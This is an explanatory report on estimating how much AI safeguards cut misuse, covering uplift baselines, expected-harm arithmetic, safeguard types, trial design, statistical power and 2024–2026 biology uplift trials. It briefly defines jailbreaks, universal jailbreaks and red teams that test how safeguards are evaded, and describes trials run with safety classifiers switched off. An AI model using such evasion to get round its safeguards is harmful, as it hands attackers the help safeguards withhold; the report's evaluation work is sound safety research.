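# Measuring how much a safeguard reduces misuse of AI: uplift trials, uplift models and their limits

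## What is uplift, and what does it mean for a safeguard to reduce misuse?

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any subject. A few users may want help with a serious crime, such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon, so developers build in safeguards to withhold that help. It is hard to measure how much harm these safeguards prevent, because harm that never happened can't be counted. Researchers estimate it by comparing levels of uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of causing a given harm when they have an AI assistant rather than only the tools they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift in nearly the same way and contrasts it with what most safety tests measure, which is whether a model ever produces dangerous content at all.

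In this report, a safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI assistant from helping people cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute uses the term a little more narrowly in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, to mean technical interventions by developers that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a system. The broader definition also includes account bans and identity checks, which act on the user more than on the model.

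### Three worlds

Estimating what a safeguard achieves means comparing the same people, with the same intended harm, in three scenarios. In the first, the developer never released the assistant, and would-be attackers use search engines, textbooks and software they already have. In the second, they also have a helpful-only model, a version of the assistant without safeguards that answers every request. In the third, they instead have the safeguarded model that the public gets. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* on these three scenarios, and call the helpful-only model "pre-mitigation" and the safeguarded model "post-mitigation". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Once a developer has released the assistant, only the third scenario exists, so estimates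 for the other two have to come from experiments or expert judgement.

Of the worlds being compared, analysts most often leave out the one with no assistant, and leaving it out can reverse a conclusion. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of language models that produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Because the same information is on the public internet, a model that only repeats it gives an attacker little help, and a safeguard that blocks it prevents little misuse. The paper uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds to what already exists without it.

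The risk left after subtracting a baseline is not always small. People made sexualised images of others without consent long before generative AI, using ordinary photo-editing software. Kapoor and colleagues still judged the marginal risk of open image models to be considerable, because the models let non-experts produce such images of specific people with much less effort. An older route to a harm is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model adds little risk, because the added risk depends on how many people could have followed that route.

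Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against their framework and found six incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly complain that reports of adversarial testing rarely include a figure for what a motivated person could do with web search alone.

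There is also some disagreement about what the no-assistant world contains. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets its baseline at the risk without any use of language models. Clymer and colleagues remove only the assistant under assessment, which leaves every rival product in place. The two baselines drift apart as other models improve. If 5 in 100 attempts would succeed with no AI at all but 10 in 100 would succeed with some freely available competitor, then a new assistant that brings the figure to 15 has an uplift of ten percentage points on one baseline and five on the other. (Whether people who meet a refusal really do turn to the competitor is a separate empirical question.)

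### One safeguard, several percentages

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 of every 100 attempts at some harm succeed without the assistant, 15 succeed with a helpful-only model, and 7 succeed with the safeguarded model.

Measured as an absolute difference, uplift is 10 percentage points for the helpful-only model (15 − 5) and 2 points for the safeguarded model (7 − 5). The safeguard therefore removes 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the uplift. But total risk, which counts all successful attempts whatever their cause, falls by only 53%, from 15% to 7%. Measured as a ratio to the unaided rate, uplift is 3 for the helpful-only model (15 ÷ 5) and 1.4 for the safeguarded model (7 ÷ 5). The ratio also falls by 53%, because the baseline cancels out when one ratio is divided by the other.

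A developer who says a safeguard removed 80% of the uplift and a critic who says it only halved the risk can therefore both be right. The gap between their figures depends on the baseline. The table shows this for three cases, in each of which the assistant adds ten points and the safeguard removes eight.

| Successes per 100 attempts: no assistant / helpful-only / safeguarded | Share of uplift removed | Share of total risk removed | Ratio to baseline, helpful-only → safeguarded |
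|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 / 2 | 80% | 80% | infinite → infinite |
| 5 / 15 / 7 | 80% | 53% | 3.0 → 1.4 |
| 50 / 60 / 52 | 80% | 13% | 1.2 → 1.04 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the primary metric. It has no units, so it can be used to compare tasks scored in different ways, and non-specialists understand it easily. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a useful flag for a wholly new capability. The ratio is much less useful for judging a safeguard. In the top row of the table, the safeguard prevents eight successes in every hundred attempts, but the ratio does not change.

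Low baselines can make ratios misleading even when the baseline is not zero. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that a trial should be able to detect on safety grounds. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% meets that standard, but a rise from 5% to 15% does not, although it produces 25 times as many additional successes per attempt.

A decision about release should depend on how much added harm remains with the safeguard in place, rather than on either percentage. A safeguard that removes 80% of a very large uplift may leave more danger than one that removes 30% of a small uplift. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask whether the expected harm added by the safeguarded assistant stays below a threshold fixed in advance. In the example, the question is whether two extra successes per hundred attempts are tolerable. OpenAI's *Preparedness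 Framework* likewise judges the likelihood of severe harm in deployment with the safeguards taken into account.

### Attempts, success and damage

Success rates become harm only after two further multiplications:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

An attempt here is a sustained effort by one actor. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts of more than two weeks, because they assume that nobody causes large-scale harm by the route in question in less time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product but splits the number of attempts into the number of actors and the number of attempts each actor makes per year.

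The probability of success is the term that a safeguard changes most directly, but a safeguard can't reduce it to zero. If the safeguard withheld all help, attackers would go back to their old tools and 5 in 100 would still succeed. So even a perfect safeguard would remove only two thirds of the total risk in the example, because the remaining third never depended on the assistant.

An assistant that makes a crime easier may also lead more people to attempt it. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year without the assistant, 140 with a helpful-only model and 110 with a safeguarded one, at the same success rates as before. Expected successes are then 5, 21 and 7.7. The safeguard reduces uplift from 16 successes a year to 2.7, or by 83%. Total risk falls by 63%, compared with 53% when the number of attempts was fixed. A trial in which experimenters recruit participants and set them a task can estimate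 the success rates, but not how many attempts people would make outside the trial.

Clymer and colleagues treat harm per success as depending mainly on society's defences, such as better-protected infrastructure, which can limit the damage from an attack that gets through. But an assistant might also help an attacker do more damage once inside, so a safeguard that withholds this help could lower harm per success as well as the success rate. Murray and colleagues allow for this. They estimated all the terms for nine types of cyberattack, using a panel of experts for one type and language models simulating experts for all nine, and found that no single term drove the increase in risk across the nine. They call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them, but the result is still a reason to be careful with any estimate that assumes a safeguard affects only the success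 rate.

### Withholding, delaying, deterring

A safeguard can reduce expected harm by three different mechanisms, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

A safeguard can reduce misuse by withholding help. If the assistant declines an attacker's request, the attacker doesn't get that piece of help from it, and their chance of success moves back towards what it would be without AI.

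A safeguard can also delay an attacker, who gets the answer only after days of failed requests or after replacing a banned account. Suppose someone is prepared to spend sixty days on a plan that would take forty with a helpful-only model. If the safeguard adds ten days, the plan can still succeed, but if it adds thirty, the plan fails. A delay that a patient attacker would wait out can stop an impatient one, so estimating prevented harm requires knowing both how long attackers persist and how long the safeguard delays them.

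Finally, a safeguard can deter misuse. People may not begin an attempt, or may abandon one, because they expect it to take effort, fail or be detected. Deterrence depends on what people believe about the safeguard, so a weak one may deter quite well if people think it is strong, and a strong one may not deter at all if nobody has heard of it.

Delay and deterrence overlap when a frustrated attacker gives up, and it is easy to count that person twice, as a failed attempt and as an attempt that never took place. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by holding the number of attempts fixed in their uplift model, which estimates expected harm from the time attackers lose. The model accounts for people giving up only through the limited time they are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues also count withheld help as delay, because they assume that attackers still make every request they would have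 made to a helpful-only model. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that it errs towards overstating the risk. Because the number of attempts is fixed, however, a person who hears about the safeguards and never starts does not appear in the calculation.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a set of measures that they expected frontier companies to use as of 2025. Refusal training and classifiers both work mainly by withholding help. Refusal training trains the model to decline requests that would help with the harm. Classifiers are separate models that screen each request before it reaches the assistant and each answer before it reaches the user, and block what they classify as harmful.

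Other measures target the user. The developer suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks, known as "know your customer" rules, make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Bans and checks slow misusers down, but the prospect of a police report is the measure most likely to deter them. Its effect is also the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory test.

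The remaining measures keep the others effective over time. The developer pays outsiders who report weaknesses and uses their reports to update the models, every 24 hours in the example. All of this depends on the developer running the model on its own servers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot withdraw access and usually cannot see how people use it.

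Much of the research on these measures concerns novices, people with little or no training in the field where the harm would be done. Clymer and colleagues also define novices as having a budget of less than $30,000. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded model answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for most requests in a field. Red teams are people whom developers pay or reward to test whether they can evade safeguards and to report what they find.

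### Whose outcome does the safeguard change?

Marketing statisticians used the word "uplift" before AI researchers did. *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* (Radcliffe and Surry, 2011) describes uplift modelling as modelling the change in behaviour that results directly from a treatment, such as direct mail. A conventional "response" model estimates the probability that a customer buys after receiving the mailing, while an uplift model estimates that probability minus the probability that the same kind of customer buys without it.

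Radcliffe and Surry report that US Bank once used a response model to choose the most promising 30% of its customers for a mailing. The mailing produced almost no additional sales, because the model had picked people who would have bought anyway. An uplift model picked a different 30%, who accounted for 90% of the additional sales that a mailing to everybody would have brought. Counting every successful attack in which the attacker used an AI assistant as harm done by AI is the same mistake, because some of those attacks might have succeeded without the assistant.

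Stochastic Solutions' *Better Targeting with Uplift Modelling* (2018), a leaflet from Radcliffe's company, divides customers into four groups by how a mailing affects whether they buy. "Sure things" buy with or without it, "lost causes" do not buy either way, "persuadables" buy only if they receive it, and "sleeping dogs" buy only if they do not. Would-be attackers can be sorted in the same way, with the safeguard as the treatment. This example assumes that access to the assistant never makes an attacker worse off. Of the 100 attempts, 5 would succeed in any of the three worlds and 85 would fail in all of them. The other 10 succeed with a helpful-only model and fail without an assistant. The safeguard stops 8 of those 10 and lets 2 through, so it changes whether an attempt succeeds in only 8 cases, even though it may refuse requests in all 100.

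Sleeping dogs, the attackers who would succeed alone but fail with AI, complicate this a little. Such an attacker might follow bad advice from an assistant or lose weeks trying to get past its safeguards. In the estimates of Murray and colleagues, expected harm from the most capable attackers fell with the AI of late 2025, because small decreases in several terms multiplied into a large overall decrease. The simulated experts attributed the fall to the friction and misleading output that such tools would bring to a skilled operation. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall is an artefact, since the simulated experts also gave ranges that were too narrow. If one attacker in the example is a sleeping dog, 11 people gain from the helpful-only model and 1 loses, but the totals are still 5 and 15.

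No experiment can show which of these cases a particular person falls into, because a customer cannot both receive and not receive the same mailing. Stochastic Solutions concedes that the sorting is a tool for thought, and *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) identifies the fact that an individual's uplift cannot be observed as the field's main challenge. If people are assigned at random and there are enough of them in each condition, the difference between the success rates estimates the average effect, but it does not show which eight attackers the safeguard stopped.

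## How is a trial of human uplift designed?

A trial of human uplift randomly assigns volunteers to work with or without an AI assistant, gives everyone the same harmless tasks, and compares the two groups' results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices answer biology questions and solve programming problems on computers. The two teams made different choices at almost every step, and each choice can raise or lower the measured uplift.

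Published reports of trials often leave out what went wrong. To learn about these problems, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 who had run such trials or were running them, and reported the results in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026). They started with researchers from known trials, asked each interviewee to suggest others, and approached 53 people in all. Two researchers then independently coded each transcript for problems and remedies. The interviewees described 16 trials, six of them about biology, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the study provides little evidence about how developers run their own trials. Two of its authors also worked on the trial by Hong and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent. RAND, the research organisation that led the interviews, also issued the study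 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and warns that papers in this series may not have had formal peer review.

### Recruiting stand-ins for attackers

Researchers can't recruit would-be terrorists, so they recruit students or professionals. If these people already know the field, they succeed without AI, which makes uplift look small. Complete beginners may fail with or without AI, and then the trial shows no difference even if the AI would have helped someone slightly better prepared. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most of their participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

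Paid volunteers also have less reason to persist than a determined attacker. The trial understates uplift if participants with AI stop questioning the assistant after a few bad answers, and overstates it if those without AI lose patience instead. Paskov and colleagues add that decisions about misuse often depend on rare individuals, while a trial estimates an average. The average can be close to zero even if AI greatly helps one participant in fifty.

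Random assignment keeps the groups comparable. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign participants, using a public source of random numbers so that outsiders could check for tampering. Zhang and colleagues randomised their 47 participants with technical backgrounds, but had the other 10 alternate between working with and without AI. Alternation lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which helps in a small sample. However, people may use what they learned with the assistant on the next task without one, which makes uplift look smaller.

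### What the control group may use

Giving the control group too few tools makes the assistant look more useful than it is, while giving it too many hides the assistant's effect. Most misuse trials allow the control group internet search, but search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries, along with every known AI tool, on the participants' devices and the network. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use a search tab that omits the summaries.

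Blocking AI for the control group gives a clean comparison with a world without AI, but someone planning a crime today has those summaries and can also download free models. A trial that lets the control group use these tools will find less uplift, so readers need to know which baseline a result uses. The interviewees therefore wanted researchers to state exactly which tools the assistant replaces and to agree on standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings.

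The control group's tools also change between trials. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task with no AI, and 8%, 11% and 14% succeed with three successive models. If each trial gives its control group the previous model, the trials of the second and third models will each measure an uplift of three percentage points, and each developer can say that its release changed little. But the third model's uplift compared with no AI is nine points. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial could avoid this by using two control groups, one with no AI and one with whatever is freely available at the time, but it would need to recruit more people.

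Control participants may cheat by secretly using AI. This is usually harder to prevent than control patients getting hold of the drug in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Such contamination improves the control group's results, which makes uplift look smaller. Hong and colleagues supplied the devices, banned study-related work outside the sessions and kept the groups in separate rooms. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them changed no conclusion. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out AI use outside their platform. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers.

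That argument implies a trade-off that Paskov and colleagues also describe. Rewards for success make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but also tempt the control group to cheat. Interviewees suggested remedies such as monitoring, staggered schedules that keep the groups apart, and an amnesty after the trial in which people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

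### Which model, and with which safeguards?

A helpful-only model shows how much help a safeguard has to withhold. If researchers test a model that refuses some requests and report the result as what the model could do without safeguards, they understate the danger. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers switched off. That does not by itself remove refusal training, so their assistants were not necessarily helpful-only. (Adding a group with the safeguarded model would measure the safeguard directly.)

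In both trials, participants could switch among models from several companies, as real attackers can. But the results then show the effect of AI assistants as a group, so a developer can't tell from them how much its own model adds.

Models also change while researchers are planning and running a trial. New ones came out on days 28 and 35 of the laboratory trial, and the researchers made them available to the AI group. Halfway through the computer-based trial, Zhang and colleagues added a model that only 11% of participants used. Updates to an existing model are harder to notice. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that, while their team was planning its experiment, a model began to refuse many more requests after an update the team could not reverse.

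If an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product over the weeks of the trial. An update that adds refusals lowers the estimate, and one that adds ability raises it. If participants have different versions at the same time, it is hard to say what the trial tested. Interviewees asked developers to guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a trial.

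### How much practice with AI?

People who have hardly used chatbots get less out of them. One interviewee expected little uplift for such a person today, but possibly much more after six months of practice. A trial that gives participants too little training therefore understates what attackers could soon do, while intensive coaching overstates what a typical novice can do now. Another interviewee complained that trials don't clearly separate what people can do now from what they could do later, since a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how people will use it over the next few years.

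Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general training before assigning the groups, so the training could not explain a difference between them. Some people in the AI group still barely used the assistants, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Researchers can also measure AI skill at recruitment and balance the groups on it, or adjust for it in the analysis.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a further condition that helps to detect unused ability, in which the model does the task alone. They divide the score of people with AI by the better of the two separate scores:

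synergy = score of people with AI ÷ the higher of (score of people alone, score of AI alone)

Suppose people alone score 20, the model alone scores 60 and people with the model score 50. Uplift is 2.5 (50/20), but synergy is 0.83 (50/60). The participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers, though with more practice they might close the gap. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on many of their tasks. The comparison is harder to make for laboratory work, because a chatbot cannot carry out the physical steps by itself.

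### The proxy task and the time allowed

The task must be harmless but still require the skills that misuse would require. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Leaving out a stage where an assistant would help makes uplift look smaller, but leaving out one where nearly everyone fails, with or without AI, makes it look larger, because participants who would have failed there now count as successes. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that one of the tasks was based on, and say that this probably narrowed the gap between the groups.

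A trial also covers only one or a few routes to a harm. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on the route studied does not rule out uplift on the others.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to test whether uplift on a proxy task predicts uplift on the task of concern. Experts would rate every task on 18 features, such as its complexity and the expertise and tools it requires, and a formula would turn the ratings of any two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and check whether pairs with high similarity scores also show similar uplift. In an invented example, a proxy with a similarity score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid.

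With the example's invented coefficients, a proxy with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The appendix also sets a low standard for validity, a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. At that minimum, one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. A harder problem is that the method needs uplift measurements on the target tasks, and nobody can ethically make them for the most dangerous targets. Researchers would have to validate proxies against harmless targets and assume that the relationship holds for harmful ones.

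The time limit matters because an assistant may make people faster without making them able to do anything new. In a short trial, that speed can be mistaken for new ability, which overstates uplift for an attacker who has months. If the limit is so short that almost everybody fails, the trial may not detect uplift at all. Recording when each participant succeeds, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information than only counting successes at the end. It also provides data for the time-cost curve used in uplift models, which shows the probability of success as a function of time spent.

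### Three ways to score the result

Researchers can score answers to benchmark questions, have experts grade a written plan, or check whether participants completed physical work.

| | Benchmark questions | Expert-graded plans | Completed laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest: software can score most answers, and participants need minutes or hours | Higher: specialists must read and score every plan | Highest: up to 156 hours per participant in the trial by Hong and colleagues, plus a staffed laboratory |
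| Realism | Low: somebody else has already defined the problem | Moderate: participants must organise the work, but only on paper | High for manual skill, though researchers supply the materials and the setting |
| Distance from real harm | Long: the participant must still plan the work and carry it out | Medium: the plan may fail in practice | Shortest, but acquisition, integration and use of the product remain |
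| Likely error | Overstates uplift if the model can answer unaided | Overstates uplift if fluent writing impresses graders | Misses uplift if almost nobody finishes |

Another weakness of benchmark questions is that the answers may be public. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the eight sets posted in full online. A leaked answer helps both groups, so it tends to shrink the difference between them. The researchers stopped using one of the sets early and asked participants not to look at the answers to the other.

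Developers have often scored written plans. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier public evaluations of harmful tasks, and several, including some by Anthropic, scored plans. Graders can disagree about what makes a plan workable, and a high score does not show that the plan's author could carry it out.

Laboratory work most closely resembles the activity that could cause harm, but counting finished projects reveals little when few people finish. Hong and colleagues therefore also defined a milestone for each task and recorded how far each participant got. Interviewees recommended measuring parts of a task for the same reason. But an assistant that helps people start may not help them finish, so more progress through the early steps is weaker evidence of danger than more completed projects.

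### Blinding and pre-registration

No placebo exists for a chatbot, so participants know whether they have one. Those with AI may work harder because they expect to succeed, and those without it may lose heart. Either effect would make the trial overstate how much the model itself helps. The trial can also understate the model's contribution if people trust the assistant too much and stop checking its answers. Paskov and colleagues note that such expectations are part of how people use AI, so removing them is not always the right aim.

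The people who judge the results can be blinded to which group each participant was in. In the laboratory trial, participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups. After the trial ended, the researchers cut the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level, because the materials they had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

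Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis in advance. Without it, a researcher who expects danger can report whichever of several measures shows uplift, and a developer who wants to release a model can report whichever does not. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan before unblinding. A public plan for a trial about weapons might reveal dangerous information, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes keep a restricted registry and review plans before data collection starts. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees similarly suggested sharing sensitive details of results only with approved readers.

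A trial also needs a rule for handling dropouts. Hong and colleagues counted all 153 people in their main analysis and treated the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions as having failed unless they had already succeeded. Excluding dropouts would undo the randomisation, since the people who quit may differ between the groups. The choice can matter, since on one task the AI group's advantage was statistically significant among regular attenders but not among everyone assigned.

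### How many people are enough?

The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference is real. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with internet search and 10% succeed with an assistant. The researchers want 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, which would wrongly report a difference in one trial out of twenty if the assistant had no effect. The standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

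n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial must detect. Halving that difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of people needed, if the other terms stay about the same. The next table applies the formula to three cases in which the assistant doubles the success rate.

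| Success rate without AI → with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 5% → 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 1% → 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Few trials have close to that much power. Of the nine evaluations they list, four give no sample size and the other five had at most 62 people per condition. The three-point steps in the "boiling frog" example would be even harder to detect. Even at 80% power, distinguishing 5% from 8% takes about 1,050 people per group, compared with about 160 for distinguishing 5% from 14%.

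Low success rates make trials inconclusive because chance can hide a real difference between the groups. In groups of 76, a 5% success rate gives about four successes and a 10% rate gives about eight, but chance commonly shifts each count by two or three, so the group with the more useful tool can have fewer successes.

The laboratory trial had low statistical power because fewer participants succeeded than expected. Pilot work had suggested that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, in which case 75 people per group would give 90% power on a one-sided test. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were also too high, since fewer than 7% of either group finished. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise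 from roughly 7% to 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from the assistant cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

A non-significant result of this kind does not show that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. This also requires a large sample. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, a trial needs about 325 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than five percentage points.

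Researchers can get more from a small trial in several ways, but each has a drawback. An easier task raises success rates but makes the trial less representative of the actual harm. If the task is too easy, the trial can't show a large ratio, because an assistant can't even double a success rate that is already above 50%. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, reduces the required sample from 430 people to about 340 but cannot establish that an assistant made people perform worse. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a more precise estimate, but they chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

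Trials with several outcomes raise a similar question, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The usual corrections reduce that risk but make real effects easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to report results both with and without a correction. Their preference for false alarms over missed dangers is reasonable for catastrophic harms, but false alarms do harm too. Paskov and colleagues warn that poor trials can lead to needless restrictions on useful products.

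### Keeping up with new models

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when newer models were already available. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, but they have to recruit new participants to repeat a trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores. A regression on past trials would give each benchmark a weight, and the weighted sum of a new model's scores would estimate its uplift. Developers would then run full trials only as spot checks, or when the estimate crossed a threshold. Paskov and colleagues, however, describe benchmarks as poor predictors of real effects when used alone. Their interviewees put more weight on shared libraries of tasks, which would make separate trials easier to compare. One interviewee suggested studying products that companies release in stages, since some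 people get access earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their ability. That could work well for measuring productivity but less well for misuse, because a developer rarely learns whether a misuser succeeded.

The forecasting proposal needs enough past trials to fit its regression. Only five of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list report an uplift ratio, and those five used different tasks and scoring methods. The regression would also need regular updates because, as people get better at using AI, the same benchmark score could correspond to a larger uplift.

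## What have uplift trials found?

The first controlled trials found little biological uplift from AI. In 2024 RAND had 45 people plan a biological attack, and teams with a chatbot and the internet did not score significantly higher than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI's 100-person trial that year also found no statistically significant uplift, although biologists with doctorates gained more than students. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this work and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It added that the trials covered only information and planning, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

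Researchers have since run trials with stronger models. Two that appeared in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, novices in a laboratory completed the main tasks no more often with AI than without it. In the other, novices answering questions on a computer did several times better with AI.

### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues report. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6%).

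The AI group used the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the classifiers cannot explain the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI than the main result.

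| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately (preparatory) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification (follow-up) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
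| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The cell culture result came closest to statistical significance. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least as much in about 6% of trials by chance, just above the usual 5% threshold. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

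Molecular cloning largely explains why the main result looks worse than the others. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who produced the virus needed only the cloning as well to count toward the main result. Of the 14 people who produced the virus with AI, only 4 had also completed the cloning, compared with 5 of the 9 who produced it without AI.

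The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but their advice on cloning often contained wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as helpful more often than any single AI model. Participants who used the models more heavily did not do significantly better at cell culture, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

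### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

So few people finished that comparing 5.2% with 6.6% gives little evidence about the direction of the effect. Two more finishers in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With 5 finishers in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance on the test that Hong and colleagues used, so even 10 finishers, twice as many as in the control group, would not have been a significant difference.

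The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to all five tasks extracts more information from the data. It assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related and uses the data to estimate how closely, so the many successes in cell culture can inform the estimates for tasks that few people completed. It also allows for some participants being more capable than others, whichever group they are in.

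On this analysis, AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.) The probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis was unplanned, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who finished.

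The upper limit also makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, such as the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of what a safety trial should be able to detect. But the limit applies to one task at a time. If a project had three independent stages and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of finishing the project by 2.9. There is no sign of such compounding in the estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, but the interval around that estimate is wide.

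The data on partial progress also favour AI. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached every step except the completion of molecular cloning. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

A safeguard can remove only the successes that AI adds, so these estimates imply a limit on how many successes it could prevent among similar novices. If the number of attempts is fixed and AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, a safeguard that withheld all help would prevent about 30% of successes (0.42 ÷ 1.42). At the upper end of the interval, it would prevent 62%. At the lower end, AI would be making people less successful, so there would be no uplift to remove.

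### Novices at a computer

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Across the eight benchmarks, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Going from 5% to 17% raises the odds about fourfold and the accuracy about 3.4 times, a large effect on either measure.

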